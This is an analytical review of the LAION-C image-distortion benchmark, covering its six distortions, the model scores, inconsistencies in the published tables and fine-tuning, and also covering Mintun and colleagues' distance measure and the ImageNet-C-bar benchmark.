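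The team drew 500 ImageNet validation images at random for each superclass and filtered them by hand, removing, for example, pictures that showed both a dog and a ball. This left 273 images per superclass, or 4,368 in total, each cropped to 224 by 224 pixels. Applying six distortions at five intensity levels produced 131,040 distorted images.

Li and colleagues chose this size so that a 3% difference between two models would be statistically significant. With 4,368 photographs, that should hold even for a single distortion at a single level, because two equally good models would rarely differ by much more than two percentage points by chance. But the benchmark has thirty versions of each photograph, so it covers far fewer different objects than images.

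Most of the models were built to choose among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For each superclass, the researchers average the probabilities that a model gives to its member classes, and they take the superclass with the highest average as the model's answer. Guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. ViT-H is a large vision transformer, a network that cuts a picture into square patches and processes them together. It was trained on LAION-2B by CLIP's method and then on ImageNet, and it gets 99.8% of the undistorted images right.

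The following settings control the six distortions.

| Distortion | Setting | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | n | 4 | 6 | 8 | 16 | 28 |
| Glitched | regions shifted | 4 | 8 | 10 | 16 | 20 |
| Glitched | shift, as share of image width | 8% | 32% | 50% | 128% | 200% |
| Glitched | colour offset in pixels | ±4 | ±8 | ±10 | ±16 | ±20 |
| Vertical Lines | vertical sections | 224 | 178 | 112 | 84 | 60 |
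| Vertical Lines | step height in pixels | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Geometric Shapes | shapes | 150 | 300 | 600 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Stickers | patches | 100 | 200 | 400 | 600 | 1,200 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | brightness change | ±50 | ±50–100 | ±100–125 | ±125–150 | ±150–255 |

### Mosaic

Mosaic replaces each square tile of the image with the patch from the ImageNet validation set that is closest to it in average colour. This destroys edges and textures and adds ones unrelated to the object. The rough layout of colours remains, so a brown dog on a lawn is still a brown shape on green. Li and colleagues say this tests whether a model can integrate the whole image without being misled by the small pictures inside it.

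The paper describes n inconsistently. The text says that the program divides the image into an n × n grid, but the caption of the parameter table calls the same numbers tile sizes. ViT-H's accuracy suggests that the caption is right, because it falls from 89.0% at level 1 to 14.7% at level 5. If n were the number of tiles per side, the image would become clearer as the level rose, from 16 tiles, each 56 pixels wide, at level 1 to 784 tiles, each 8 pixels wide, at level 5. It is also hard to believe that any model could recognise 89% of objects from 16 coloured blocks.

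So n is almost certainly the width of a tile in pixels. A 224-pixel image then has the following tiles:

| Level | Tile width | Tiles per side | Tiles in total | ViT-H accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 px | 56 | 3,136 | 89.0% |
| 2 | 6 px | about 37 | about 1,400 | 71.9% |
| 3 | 8 px | 28 | 784 | 35.8% |
| 4 | 16 px | 14 | 196 | 14.3% |
| 5 | 28 px | 8 | 64 | 14.7% |

On this reading, the claimed ability applies only to part of the distortion. A tile at level 1 has 16 pixels, too few to show a butterfly or anything else that could mislead a model, so the picture must look much like a pixelated one, and ImageNet-C already includes pixelation. When asked to explain its answer for a level 1 mosaic, Gemini 1.5 Pro described the image as "highly pixelated" and misidentified the fish in it as a dog. At level 5, the tiles are large enough to contain distracting details, but only 64 patches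 of colour are left to show the object.

### Glitched and Vertical Lines

Glitched moves random rectangular regions of the image sideways, offsets the colour channels and overlays horizontal lines. At level 1, it moves four regions by 8% of the width, which is about 18 pixels. At level 5, it moves twenty regions by up to 200%. (This must be a limit or involve some wrapping around, since a region moved two full widths to the side would simply leave the picture.)

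Vertical Lines divides the image into narrow vertical sections and each section into short steps. In each step it draws a small line in the average colour of the area, tilted slightly to follow the local contour. Level 5 uses 60 sections and steps of 8 pixels, which gives about 1,680 line segments. The distortion preserves colours and the coarse layout but removes fine texture and breaks up contours.

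Li and colleagues intend both distortions to remove texture, such as the pattern of an animal's fur, because earlier research had found that networks trained on ImageNet rely heavily on it. Vertical Lines suits this purpose well, but Glitched suits it less well because moving a piece of a dog does not change the fur on it. The colour offset in Glitched damages fine texture, but the distortion's more obvious effect is to break up the arrangement of the parts. A model could therefore do well on Glitched by recognising a displaced ear or wheel and ignoring its position, without perceiving the global shape.

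Vertical Lines also does more than remove detail. The lines add contours that were not in the photograph, which probably lowers accuracy further. At level 5, it keeps more than twice as many colour samples as Mosaic at level 3 (1,680 against 784), yet ViT-H gets only 19.4% of the images right, compared with 35.8% for the mosaics. At level 1, where there are as many segments as pixels, accuracy is already down to 79.9%.

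### Geometric Shapes and Stickers

Geometric Shapes covers the image with squares, circles, stars and other figures, which hide parts of the object and change the overall colours. Undamaged fragments of the original photograph remain visible in the gaps. Li and colleagues link this distortion to amodal completion, the ability to perceive a partly hidden object as whole. Someone looking at a dog behind a fence, for example, sees one dog rather than several strips. Psychologists have observed this ability even in infants.

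The task doesn't require completion, though, because a visible paw may be enough to classify the image as "dog". A test of completion would need a question whose answer depends on the hidden parts, such as whether two visible fragments belong to the same animal.

For Stickers, the program pastes 16 × 16 pixel patches from ImageNet validation images at random positions. The top level uses 1,200 patches, many of them overlapping, although 196 would be enough to tile the picture exactly. Only a few slivers of the object and its background remain visible. Unlike a plain star or circle, each sticker shows part of another scene. The claimed ability is the same as for Mosaic, which is to integrate the whole image without being misled by local details.

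### Luminance Checkerboard

The last distortion divides the image into a 14 × 14 grid and alternately brightens and darkens the cells. This adds strong artificial edges and removes the normal pattern of light and shade, but the texture and contours inside each cell mostly survive at the lower levels. Li and colleagues compare the task to adjusting to local lighting, as people do when they look at something half in shadow.

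At level 5 the change is between 150 and 255 units. If the scale is the usual one from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and the program clips values to that range, a brightened cell keeps detail only where the original was dark, and a darkened cell only where it was bright. Much of the picture then turns plain white or black. ViT-H still classifies 56.6% of these images correctly, and over 90% at every lower level. This makes Luminance Checkerboard by far the easiest of the six distortions for strong models, although it looks just as strange as the others. It may be a distortion that is rare on the web but that models can handle without training on it.

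Li and colleagues suggest that vision transformers do well here because they work on patches and can extract information from light and dark regions separately. The cells are 16 pixels wide, which is also the patch size of several of the models. If the image is not rescaled, each patch in these models lies within one cell and crosses no artificial edge. But two of them, ViT-B and BEiT-v2-L, score only 71.4% and 70.2%. ViT-L, trained by OpenAI's CLIP method, scores 98.6% with 14-pixel patches, most of which would cross an edge. The match between patch and cell size therefore does not explain the best scores. Differences in training are a more likely reason, since BEiT-v2-L and ViT-L are about the same size.

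### Whether the scores fit the claimed abilities

If two distortions test the same ability, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other. The table gives accuracy on each distortion, averaged over the five levels, for some of the models Li and colleagues tested. The second column shows which models were trained to fill in hidden parts of images.

| Model | Masked training | Mosaic | Vertical Lines | Glitched | Luminance | Shapes | Stickers |
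|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | yes | 48.8% | 53.6% | 70.8% | 97.2% | 81.0% | 53.4% |
| EVA02-L | yes | 53.6% | 58.2% | 78.2% | 93.6% | 76.4% | 40.6% |
| BEiT-v2-L | yes | 52.4% | 44.8% | 63.2% | 70.2% | 11.8% | 43.8% |
| ViT-H | no | 45.2% | 51.2% | 69.8% | 88.2% | 64.4% | 24.6% |
| ViT-L | no | 52.6% | 49.8% | 68.2% | 98.6% | 55.4% | 22.4% |
| ConvNeXt-XXL | no | 53.0% | 53.4% | 71.8% | 77.4% | 52.2% | 20.8% |
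| ResNet-50 | no | 28.0% | 18.8% | 20.8% | 23.4% | 21.2% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | not public | 34.9% | 37.0% | 46.2% | 84.4% | 60.9% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | not public | 34.9% | 37.0% | 46.2% | 84.4% | 60.9% | 38.1% |

The paper's main table lists 16 models besides GPT-4o and Gemini. These 16 rank in almost the same order on Glitched and Vertical Lines, with a rank correlation of 0.96 (where 1 means an identical order). This is consistent with the idea that both test recognition without texture.

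Mosaic and Stickers are both supposed to test the integration of the whole image, but the rank correlation between their scores is only 0.77, compared with 0.93 for Mosaic and Vertical Lines. That makes sense, since Mosaic and Vertical Lines both replace the entire picture with a coarse version in roughly the right colours, whereas Stickers leaves some parts untouched and hides the rest. The pattern of scores seems to reflect what a distortion does to the pixels more than the ability it was meant to test. These correlations are crude, because there are only 16 models and the strong ones tend to do well on everything.

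### Masked training as exposure

The Stickers distortion divides the models most sharply. The four models trained on masked images score between 34.6% and 53.4%. None of the other twelve scores above 24.6%, not even ViT-H, which is larger than BEiT-v2-L.

Li and colleagues suggest that this kind of training, called masked image modelling, might explain why models perform so well on occluded images. If they are right, Stickers is less new to these models than a search of their training images would indicate, because training included incomplete pictures many millions of times, even if no training image contains a sticker. The training task isn't quite the same as the test, because the hidden areas in training are blank, while a sticker contains a misleading piece of something else.

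The results for Geometric Shapes don't fit this explanation. The shapes hide about as much of the object as the stickers do, so masked training should help with both. It seems to help the two EVA models, which score highest on Geometric Shapes. But BEiT-v2-L scores only 11.8%, about half the score of the much older ResNet-50 design and not far above guessing. A smaller BEiT-v2 model scores 11.4%.

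Perhaps BEiT-v2-L can ignore foreign patches that look like photographs, but not those with flat colours and sharp outlines. The published numbers may also contain an error. The paper reports the accuracy of ViT-H both as an average for each distortion and level by level. The two reports agree for Mosaic, Vertical Lines, Glitched and Luminance Checkerboard. For Geometric Shapes, however, the separate levels average about 12%, while the main table gives 64.4%. For Stickers, they average about 45%, against 24.6% in the main table.

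The unexpected averages, 12% and 45%, are close to BEiT-v2-L's scores of 11.8% and 43.8%. Someone may have copied results from the wrong model into the level-by-level table, in which case BEiT-v2-L's scores are correct and still need an explanation. Or different test runs may have used different versions of the Geometric Shapes and Stickers images. BEiT-v2-L would then look unusual only because it was tested on different images. The paper doesn't give enough information to tell which happened, so the BEiT-v2 results are weak evidence both for and against the effect of masked training.

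Without them, the case for masked training rests on the EVA models. EVA-G beats ViT-H by 29 points on Stickers and by 17 on Geometric Shapes, but it also trained on other data and uses higher-resolution images (560 pixels a side against 336). To isolate the effect of masking, someone would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with it and one without. Li and colleagues suggested masked training as a hypothesis but did not test it.

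### Answering from the background or from the stickers

A model can also classify a Stickers image correctly without extracting any features of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that some vision transformers do this by using the background between the stickers. The 16 broad classes probably make this easier. LAION-C counts all of ImageNet's more than one hundred dog breeds as "dog", so a model that guesses from a strip of grass has a fair chance of being right. In ImageNet's original task, it would still have to choose among the breeds. Background helps less with bottles and tools, which can appear almost anywhere, so accuracy for each class would give a first hint of how much models depend on it. A more direct test would be to cover the object completely and leave the background unchanged, so that any accuracy above chance would have to come from the background. Li and colleagues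 did neither, and they leave the question of which cues the models use to future work.

The distortion's stated purpose is to test object recognition, so a correct answer based on the background is a false positive. For someone who needs a model to find boats in bad conditions, though, its use of the water may be an advantage.

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro tend to make the opposite mistake. When they get a Stickers image wrong, according to Li and colleagues, they have typically gone by the contents of the stickers and ignored the background and the overall structure of the image. GPT-4o did something similar with a level 4 mosaic of a fruit. It answered "butterfly" and gave as its reason that many of the small images showed butterflies. (Such explanations are not always a reliable account of how a model reached its answer.)

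Stickers and Mosaic were designed to provoke this error, yet both models score higher on Stickers than ViT-H does. The score alone therefore doesn't show whether the stickers mislead a model. To find out, one would have to check how often the wrong answers name something on a sticker. This would be easy to automate if the program recorded which ImageNet image each patch came from.

The wording of the question may also contribute to these errors. The researchers asked GPT-4o and Gemini, "What is the main object in this image?" They warned the models that the distortion might be strong, but not that it might consist of pieces of other pictures. If hundreds of stickers cover a dog and one shows a recognisable bottle, "bottle" is not an absurd answer. A distortion is supposed to leave the correct label unchanged, but with enough stickers it becomes debatable whether the dog is still the main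 object.

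## Setting intensity levels and checking that images stay recognisable

The intensity levels the designers choose determine how many stickers cover a dog, and therefore whether the dog is still the main object. If the levels are too mild, every model gets nearly everything right and their scores barely differ. Every model guesses when the levels are too harsh, and nobody could confirm the label without looking up the original photograph.

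### From near-perfect to chance

Psychophysics is the branch of psychology that measures how perception changes with the physical properties of what people see or hear. To choose levels, a psychophysicist usually tries several strengths on a few observers and picks a range that runs from almost no errors to pure guessing. Accuracy plotted against strength gives a curve called the psychometric function. For a distortion of strength s, it has roughly the form

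$$\psi(s)=\gamma+(1-\gamma-\lambda)\,F(s)$$

where F(s) falls from 1 to 0 as the distortion gets stronger. γ is the accuracy of pure guessing, and λ is the rate of slips that observers make even on easy pictures, for example by clicking on the wrong icon. For LAION-C's 16 equally large classes, γ is 6.25%. A model that answered "dog" every time would get the same score. With 4,368 pictures for each distortion and level, a model that guesses at random will rarely score below 5.5% or above 7.0%.

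Li and colleagues followed this practice. They set the top level of each distortion where either people or ViT-B, a medium-sized vision transformer, fell to chance, and chose the other levels to give a gradual decline in accuracy. Because only one of the two had to fail, other observers may still do well at the top level. The much larger ViT-H correctly classifies 47.1% of images at the top level of Glitched and 56.6% at that of Luminance Checkerboard. Both scores are far above chance, although Li and colleagues expected no model to perform well at the hardest levels.

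As a result, the same level number means different things for different distortions. Psychophysicists often compare conditions by the strength at which accuracy is halfway between its best value and chance. With 16 classes, that halfway point is about 53%. ViT-H's accuracy falls to that point between levels 2 and 3 on Mosaic, just before level 3 on Vertical Lines, and between levels 4 and 5 on Glitched. On Luminance Checkerboard, it stays above 53% at every level.

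### What floors and ceilings do to an average

LAION-C's score for a distortion is the average accuracy over its five levels. Levels at which models are nearly perfect (a ceiling) or guessing (a floor) contribute almost nothing to the differences between models, but they count as much as the others. Here is an invented example:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
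| Model A | 99% | 80% | 50% | 6% | 6% | 48.2% |
| Model B | 99% | 60% | 30% | 6% | 6% | 40.2% |

Model A scores 20 points higher than the other model at the intensity levels where their scores differ, but only 8 points higher on average across all levels. A benchmark with more intermediate levels would show a larger average gap between the same two models.

Floors also lower the absolute score. A model that was perfect at three levels and guessed at the other two would average 62.5%, the same as a model that scored 62.5% at every level, although the two would behave very differently in use. The average also depends on which levels the designers chose. If Li and colleagues had added a milder level below the first, nearly every model would have scored higher without being any more robust. LAION-C averages are therefore more useful for comparing models than for measuring how robust any one model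 is.

A level at which current models do no better than chance is still useful. It shows where the accuracy curve ends, and better models can improve on it, but only if the images still contain something to recognise.

### How much of the picture the stickers cover

For Stickers, simple geometry gives an estimate of what is left. LAION-C's images are 224 pixels on each side, or 50,176 pixels in total, and a sticker is 16 by 16, or 256 pixels. Suppose that the stickers have the same size on the final image and that every pixel is equally likely to be under any given sticker. One sticker then misses a pixel with probability 1 − 256/50,176, or 195/196. All n stickers miss it with that probability raised to the power n, so the expected share of the picture that they cover is

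$$1-\left(1-\frac{256}{50176}\right)^n$$

When 196 stickers are placed at random, they overlap and cover only about 63% of the picture, although the same number could tile it exactly. The next table compares the formula with the share of the object that Li and colleagues report the stickers hide.

| Level | Stickers | Picture covered, by the formula | Object hidden, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
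| 1 | 100 | 40.0% | 65.8% |
| 2 | 200 | 64.0% | 76.5% |
| 3 | 400 | 87.1% | 86.2% |
| 4 | 600 | 95.4% | 89.5% |
| 5 | 1,200 | 99.8% | 91.6% |

The reported figures are higher than the formula's at the first two levels and lower at the last two. The difference between the object and the whole picture doesn't explain this. Li and colleagues place the stickers uniformly at random, so an object should on average lose the same share of its area as the picture does. The stickers will sometimes miss a small object and sometimes cover it completely, but this evens out over thousands of pictures.

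How the program handles borders could matter a little. If it keeps every sticker wholly inside the picture, it is more likely to cover pixels near the centre than pixels at the edge. Coverage of a central object would then rise from 40% to about 44% at level 1, still far from 66%, and to 99.9% at level 5, making the mismatch there slightly worse.

A different sticker size doesn't explain it either, because the stickers would have to be about 23 pixels wide for 100 of them to hide 65.8% of the object, but about 10 pixels wide for 1,200 to hide only 91.6%.

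The most likely explanation is that the reported figures measure something other than covered area. Let u be the share of the picture that the formula leaves uncovered. At all five levels, the share of the object reported as visible is within 0.3 percentage points of

$$8.3\%+0.43\,u$$

That fit uses only five points to set two numbers, but it suggests that the stickers land as the formula assumes. Taken literally, it means that about 8% of a fully covered object was counted as visible, and about half of a fully uncovered object as hidden. The first error could arise if a program compared the two images pixel by pixel and missed stickers that matched the original colour. The second is harder to explain, and Li and colleagues don't describe how they made the measurement.

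If the formula is right, the top level would hide much more of the image than the "92% hidden" figure, leaving only about 108 of the 50,176 original pixels. If the program keeps the stickers inside the picture, about 3.5% of the pixels would remain, but nearly all in a thin rim along the edges, where a photograph usually shows background.

### Fine-tuning a model on the distortions

Li and colleagues tested more directly whether the distorted images can still be classified. They fine-tuned ViT-H, continuing its training on images with LAION-C's distortions. The photographs came from ImageNet's training set, whereas the benchmark uses the validation set, so the model could not simply memorise the test pictures. The training used more than 336,000 images, drawn evenly from the 16 classes. If they were also spread evenly over the distortions and levels, the model trained on about 11,200 images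 for each combination of distortion and level.

Each cell in the following table gives ViT-H's accuracy in percent before and after fine-tuning.

| Distortion | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 89.0 → 96.3 | 71.9 → 93.0 | 35.8 → 88.7 | 14.3 → 69.6 | 14.7 → 47.7 |
| Vertical Lines | 79.9 → 95.9 | 70.1 → 94.9 | 50.8 → 94.1 | 36.1 → 92.4 | 19.4 → 90.0 |
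| Glitched | 95.9 → 98.6 | 86.2 → 97.5 | 63.6 → 95.4 | 55.6 → 94.2 | 47.1 → 93.4 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 99.7 → 99.6 | 98.4 → 99.2 | 95.1 → 98.8 | 90.7 → 98.5 | 56.6 → 92.5 |
| Geometric Shapes | 30.9 → 99.4 | 11.2 → 98.6 | 6.7 → 93.6 | 6.6 → 85.9 | 6.3 → 73.7 |
| Stickers | 97.3 → 98.8 | 77.8 → 96.5 | 28.7 → 63.7 | 14.9 → 31.8 | 8.1 → 14.3 |

Accuracy on undistorted pictures barely changed, from 99.8% to 99.2%.

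Fine-tuning raises accuracy at the top level of Vertical Lines from 19.4% to 90.0%. The pictures therefore contained enough information to classify most of them, even though the model initially failed to do so. At the top level of Stickers, accuracy reaches only 14.3% even after training on the same distortion. This is better than guessing, but it leaves little room for a future model to improve. Li and colleagues acknowledge that Stickers and Mosaic may have been too difficult at the highest levels.

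The Stickers results are also relevant to the disagreement about covered area. The fine-tuned model's accuracy drops from 63.7% at level 3 to 14.3% at level 5. According to the formula, the visible share of the picture falls from 12.9% to 0.2% between these levels, which would explain such a large drop, whereas the reported figures show the visible share of the object falling only from 13.8% to 8.4%.

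A floor effect can hide a real difference in difficulty between intensity levels, as it does for Mosaic. Before fine-tuning, ViT-H scores 14.3% at level 4 and 14.7% at level 5, so the two levels look equally hard. After fine-tuning, it scores 69.6% and 47.7%, so the level 5 images contain less information, or at least less that the model could learn to use.

One could use these results to compare scores more fairly, by measuring how much of the distance from chance to the fine-tuned accuracy a model covers. At the highest intensity level, ViT-H scores lower on Mosaic than on Vertical Lines (14.7% against 19.4%). But it covers 20% of the distance on Mosaic and only 16% on Vertical Lines, because the fine-tuned accuracy is much lower on Mosaic.

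### Two sets of figures that disagree

The paper's summary table and its level-by-level results give different scores for ViT-H on Geometric Shapes and Stickers before fine-tuning. The Stickers scores after fine-tuning also differ. On the other four distortions, the two sets of scores match to within about 1.5 points both before and after fine-tuning.

| Distortion | Summary table | Average of the five levels |
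|---|---|---|
| Geometric Shapes | 64.4% → 89.8% | 12.3% → 90.2% |
| Stickers | 24.6% → 67.4% | 45.4% → 61.0% |

Fine-tuning appears to improve accuracy on Geometric Shapes by 25 or 78 points, and on Stickers by 43 or 16, depending on which table is used.

The summary table is more believable for the scores before fine-tuning. Four other models in the paper that, like ViT-H, were trained with CLIP's method average between 37.6% and 55.4% on Geometric Shapes and between 19.2% and 23.2% on Stickers. The table's 64.4% and 24.6% for ViT-H fit that pattern better than the level-by-level averages of 12.3% and 45.4%. This supports the suspicion that the level-by-level scores belong to a different model, perhaps BEiT-v2-L. If so, the 8.1% quoted for the top level of Stickers isn't ViT-H's score.

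Such a mix-up would not explain why the Stickers scores also differ after fine-tuning. For the average to be 67.4%, the five levels' scores would have to add up to about 32 points more than they do. Levels 1 and 2 are already so close to 100% that together they could rise by less than five points. The other three levels would have to be an average of about nine points higher, so accuracy at the top level might be well above 14.3%. Perhaps the researchers used a different set of Stickers images, or a different training run, for each table.

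Li and colleagues posted the paper in June 2025 as the camera-ready version, the final text for the proceedings, so the published paper probably contains the same mismatch. Anyone who relies on these numbers should check them against the published tables or rerun the model, since the images and evaluation code are public. The figures for the other four distortions are safer to use. The fine-tuned scores for Geometric Shapes agree closely between the tables, so the evidence that this distortion is learnable doesn't depend on which scores before fine-tuning are correct.

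### What the fine-tuned model may have learned

No classifier can do better, on average, than one that always names the most probable class given the distorted picture x′. The accuracy of that ideal classifier is

$$A^{*}=\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{y}P(y\mid x')\big]$$

Apart from sampling error, any real model's accuracy is a lower bound on A*. The fine-tuning results therefore show that at least 90% accuracy is possible at the top level of Vertical Lines. The 14.3% on Stickers may not be the maximum, since better training might raise it, but a large improvement seems unlikely with so little of the picture left.

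Li and colleagues also use the fine-tuned scores as an upper bound on what a normal model can be expected to achieve. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but their ViT-L exceeds this bound on Luminance Checkerboard. It averages 98.6% without any fine-tuning on the distortions, slightly more than the fine-tuned ViT-H's 97.8%.

The larger problem is that A* includes every kind of clue. Fine-tuning shows that the pictures contain information about their labels, but it doesn't show that this information comes from the object. Li and colleagues think the fine-tuned model probably relies on spurious features that people would not use. They ran the experiment only to measure how much learnable signal was left.

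Results at the top level of Mosaic suggest that a model may need to see little of the object. The small pictures inside the tiles add no information about it, so the photograph is probably reduced to an eight-by-eight grid of colours, too coarse to show a dog's eyes or ears. The fine-tuned model is still right 47.7% of the time. It may have learned the rough outlines of large objects, but it may also have learned that boats tend to appear with blue and snakes with brown.

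The 1,680 coloured line segments of Vertical Lines can show much more of an object's shape, so the 90% there could well come from the object. One could test this by applying the distortion to photographs with misleading backgrounds. *SwordBench* uses CounterAnimal, a collection that shows 45 kinds of animal in both typical and unusual surroundings, such as polar bears on snow and on grass. CLIP does markedly worse on the unusual photographs even without distortion. If fine-tuning on Vertical Lines helped much more with the typical photographs than with the unusual ones, most of the gain would probably come from the background. The test would cover only some of LAION-C's classes, such as birds and snakes, because CounterAnimal has no chairs or bottles.

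### Whether the label survives

Li and colleagues describe LAION-C as a covariate shift, which means the distortions should leave P(Y|X) unchanged. This is easy to accept for a mildly distorted picture but harder for one under 1,200 stickers. Someone who saw only the stickered picture could not work out the label, because very similar pictures could have started as a boat, a chair or a snake.

Covariate shift doesn't require the label to be certain. Suppose only a thin strip of water remains visible, and 60% of such pictures in both the training data and the test set show boats. P(Y|X) is then the same in both, although the best guess, "boat", is wrong 40% of the time. The formal condition can hold even when nobody can recognise the object, so it doesn't guarantee a fair test of recognition.

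But once pictures are ambiguous, the condition itself becomes fragile. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(y\mid x)\propto P(x\mid y)\,P(y)$$

where P(y) is how common each class is. In a clear photograph of a dog, P(x|y) is so much larger for "dog" than for anything else that P(y) hardly matters. In an unreadable picture, P(x|y) is about the same for every class, and P(y) decides the answer. Dog breeds make up over a third of the 285 ImageNet classes behind LAION-C's 16 groups. For an unreadable picture from those classes, "dog" would be the best guess. In LAION-C that guess is right only 6.25% of the time, because all 16 groups are the same size. P(Y|X) has then changed for exactly those pictures that the distortion made unreadable.

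For ordinary classifiers, the scoring method largely corrects this by averaging the probabilities in each group instead of adding them, so "dog" gains no advantage from having many breeds. If the model's probabilities are accurate, averaging gives the right answer for groups of equal size. But GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro return a single word, so the researchers can't correct for any preference these models have for common classes. At the strongest distortion levels, part of the difference between them and the other models may come from how they guess.

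Designers can avoid the problem by leaving out levels at which the object has disappeared. *SwordBench* left out ImageNet-C's level 5 for this reason and ran its main noise tests at level 4. The images must stay readable because *SwordBench* measures whether removing the trace of a distortion from a model's internal representation restores the accuracy the model had on the clean image. Removing the trace can't restore accuracy if the distortion has already destroyed the information the model needs.

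Recognisability was judged by looking at the pictures. For LAION-C, the fine-tuning results allow a more systematic rule, such as dropping any level at which the fine-tuned model still gets most pictures wrong. Based on the level-by-level figures, this would remove levels 4 and 5 of Stickers and level 5 of Mosaic. The top levels of the other four distortions would stay, although a high score there could still come from cues in the background.

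## Measuring how far the distortions lie from the training data

A distortion that leaves every picture readable can still be familiar to a model that has trained on something similar, and the similarity isn't always obvious. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained small networks on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and tested them on motion blur, which none of the networks had trained on. Networks whose augmentation shifted or bent the pictures did much better than a network trained on clean pictures, while augmentation with colour changes brought no gain. The training program laid several altered copies of a picture over one another, and a picture laid over shifted copies of itself looks blurred.

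Banning the test distortions from training, as ImageNet-C's rules do, doesn't guarantee that they are new to a model. Researchers also have to measure how close the training images come to those distortions.

### The average and the nearest example

Mintun and colleagues needed a distance between changes to images that ignores what the images show. They took a network trained without the augmentations under study and used its last hidden layer, the list of numbers from which it computes its answer, as the features $\hat f(x)$ of an image x. To describe a change t, such as a blur, they averaged how far it moves those features over a fixed sample of images $D_S$:

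$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_S}\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big]$$

Subtracting the features of the clean image removes most of what is specific to the dog or the ship in it.

Augmentations and test distortions are both random, so each is a distribution over changes: $p_a$ for the augmentations and $p_c$ for the distortion. Write $m_a$ for the average of f over the augmentations and $m_c$ for its average over random versions of the distortion. One way to compare the two is by these averages:

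$$d_{\text{mean}}(p_a,p_c)=\|m_a-m_c\|$$

The researchers proposed a different measure, the minimal sample distance (MSD). It draws a finite set A of augmentations and keeps only the one closest to the average test distortion:

$$d_{\text{MSD}}(p_a,p_c)=\min_{a\in A}\|f(a)-m_c\|$$

Suppose there is only one feature, and the test distortion lies at 10. One augmentation scheme produces 99 samples at 0 and one at 9.5, and another produces 100 samples at 6. The second scheme is much closer to the test distortion when measured by the averages (4 against 9.9), but the first is closer when measured by MSD (0.5 against 4).

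To see which distance predicts errors, Mintun and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur and tested them on impulse noise alone. As they reduced the share of training images with impulse noise, the mean-based distance grew linearly. The MSD and the error both stayed low until almost none of the training images had the noise, so a few close examples helped nearly as much as many.

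Even a 1% share of noisy pictures can be a large number. Another experiment in the same paper would normally use about five million augmented pictures in a training run. If the mixing runs were as long, 1% would be 50,000 noisy pictures, all from the ten classes in the test. A web-scale training set may contain far fewer good examples of a rare distortion, and their captions may not always name the object.

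The main experiment used nine simple image changes, five geometric and four of colour, which combine into 512 augmentation schemes. The researchers trained a network with each scheme, tested it on the CIFAR-10 version of ImageNet-C, and compared its error on every distortion with the scheme's MSD. The rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 distortions and reached 0.90 for impulse noise. It was low for pixelation (0.35), JPEG compression (0.33) and brightness (0.27). Mintun and colleagues suggest that the correlation is low for brightness because it is a single property that already varies a lot between clean pictures, so the features used to compute MSD may not represent the change well. Computing the features with a different network gave similar results, though the correlation for brightness fell to 0.08.

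They also separated the effect of having similar examples from that of having many, and found that adding a new kind of example helped more than repeating an old one. AugMix, a popular augmentation method, randomly combines chains of simple edits. A random selection of about 1,000 of its transforms worked as well as the full method. Training only on the transforms closest to the test distortions raised accuracy by about one percentage point, whereas training only on the most distant ones lowered it by about five.

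### Choosing distortions that are far from ImageNet-C

Mintun and colleagues then built a second benchmark, ImageNet-C-bar, to find out whether augmentation methods that do well on ImageNet-C also cope with distortions unlike it. They chose its distortions as follows:

1. They adapted 30 new distortions from common image filters and noise patterns. Each came in ten strengths, all of them readable by people.
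2. For each distortion, they formed groups of five strengths whose errors, for a baseline network, had about the same spread as ImageNet-C's.
3. They sampled 100,000 candidate benchmarks. Each contained ten distortions, with one group of strengths per distortion, and had an average baseline error within 1% of ImageNet-C's.
4. For every distortion and strength in a candidate, they found the closest one in ImageNet-C by the mean-based distance. The average of these distances was the candidate's distance from ImageNet-C.
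5. They ranked the 30 distortions by how much each contributed to these distances, repeated the procedure five times, and kept the top ten. Where several candidates contained the same ten distortions, they took the one with the baseline error closest to ImageNet-C's.

The ten distortions include plasma noise, a checkerboard that hides parts of the picture, concentric sine waves, and sparkles. Holding the baseline error fixed in the third step matters most for LAION-C. Mintun and colleagues reasoned that stronger distortions probably lie farther away, so selecting for distance alone would mostly pick the hardest distortions at their highest strengths.

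For each augmentation method, the next table gives the trained networks' errors on the two benchmarks and their improvement over the baseline.

| Method | What it does to training pictures | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | default augmentation only | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | applies a learned mix of ordinary edits | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
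| Stylized-ImageNet | repaints them in other styles | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| AugMix | overlays chains of simple edits | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian | adds noise in square patches | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| ANT | adds noise learned to fool the network | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | alters a network's internal version of them | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 | 6.7 |
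| DeepAugment and AugMix | both | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every method loses part of its advantage. Patch Gaussian keeps only about an eighth, which makes sense because it mainly adds noise and ImageNet-C has three kinds of noise. AugMix and DeepAugment, which change pictures in more varied ways, keep more than half. Results also vary widely within ImageNet-C-bar. DeepAugment with AugMix cuts the baseline's error by 31 points on single-frequency noise but by only about two on inverse sparkles.

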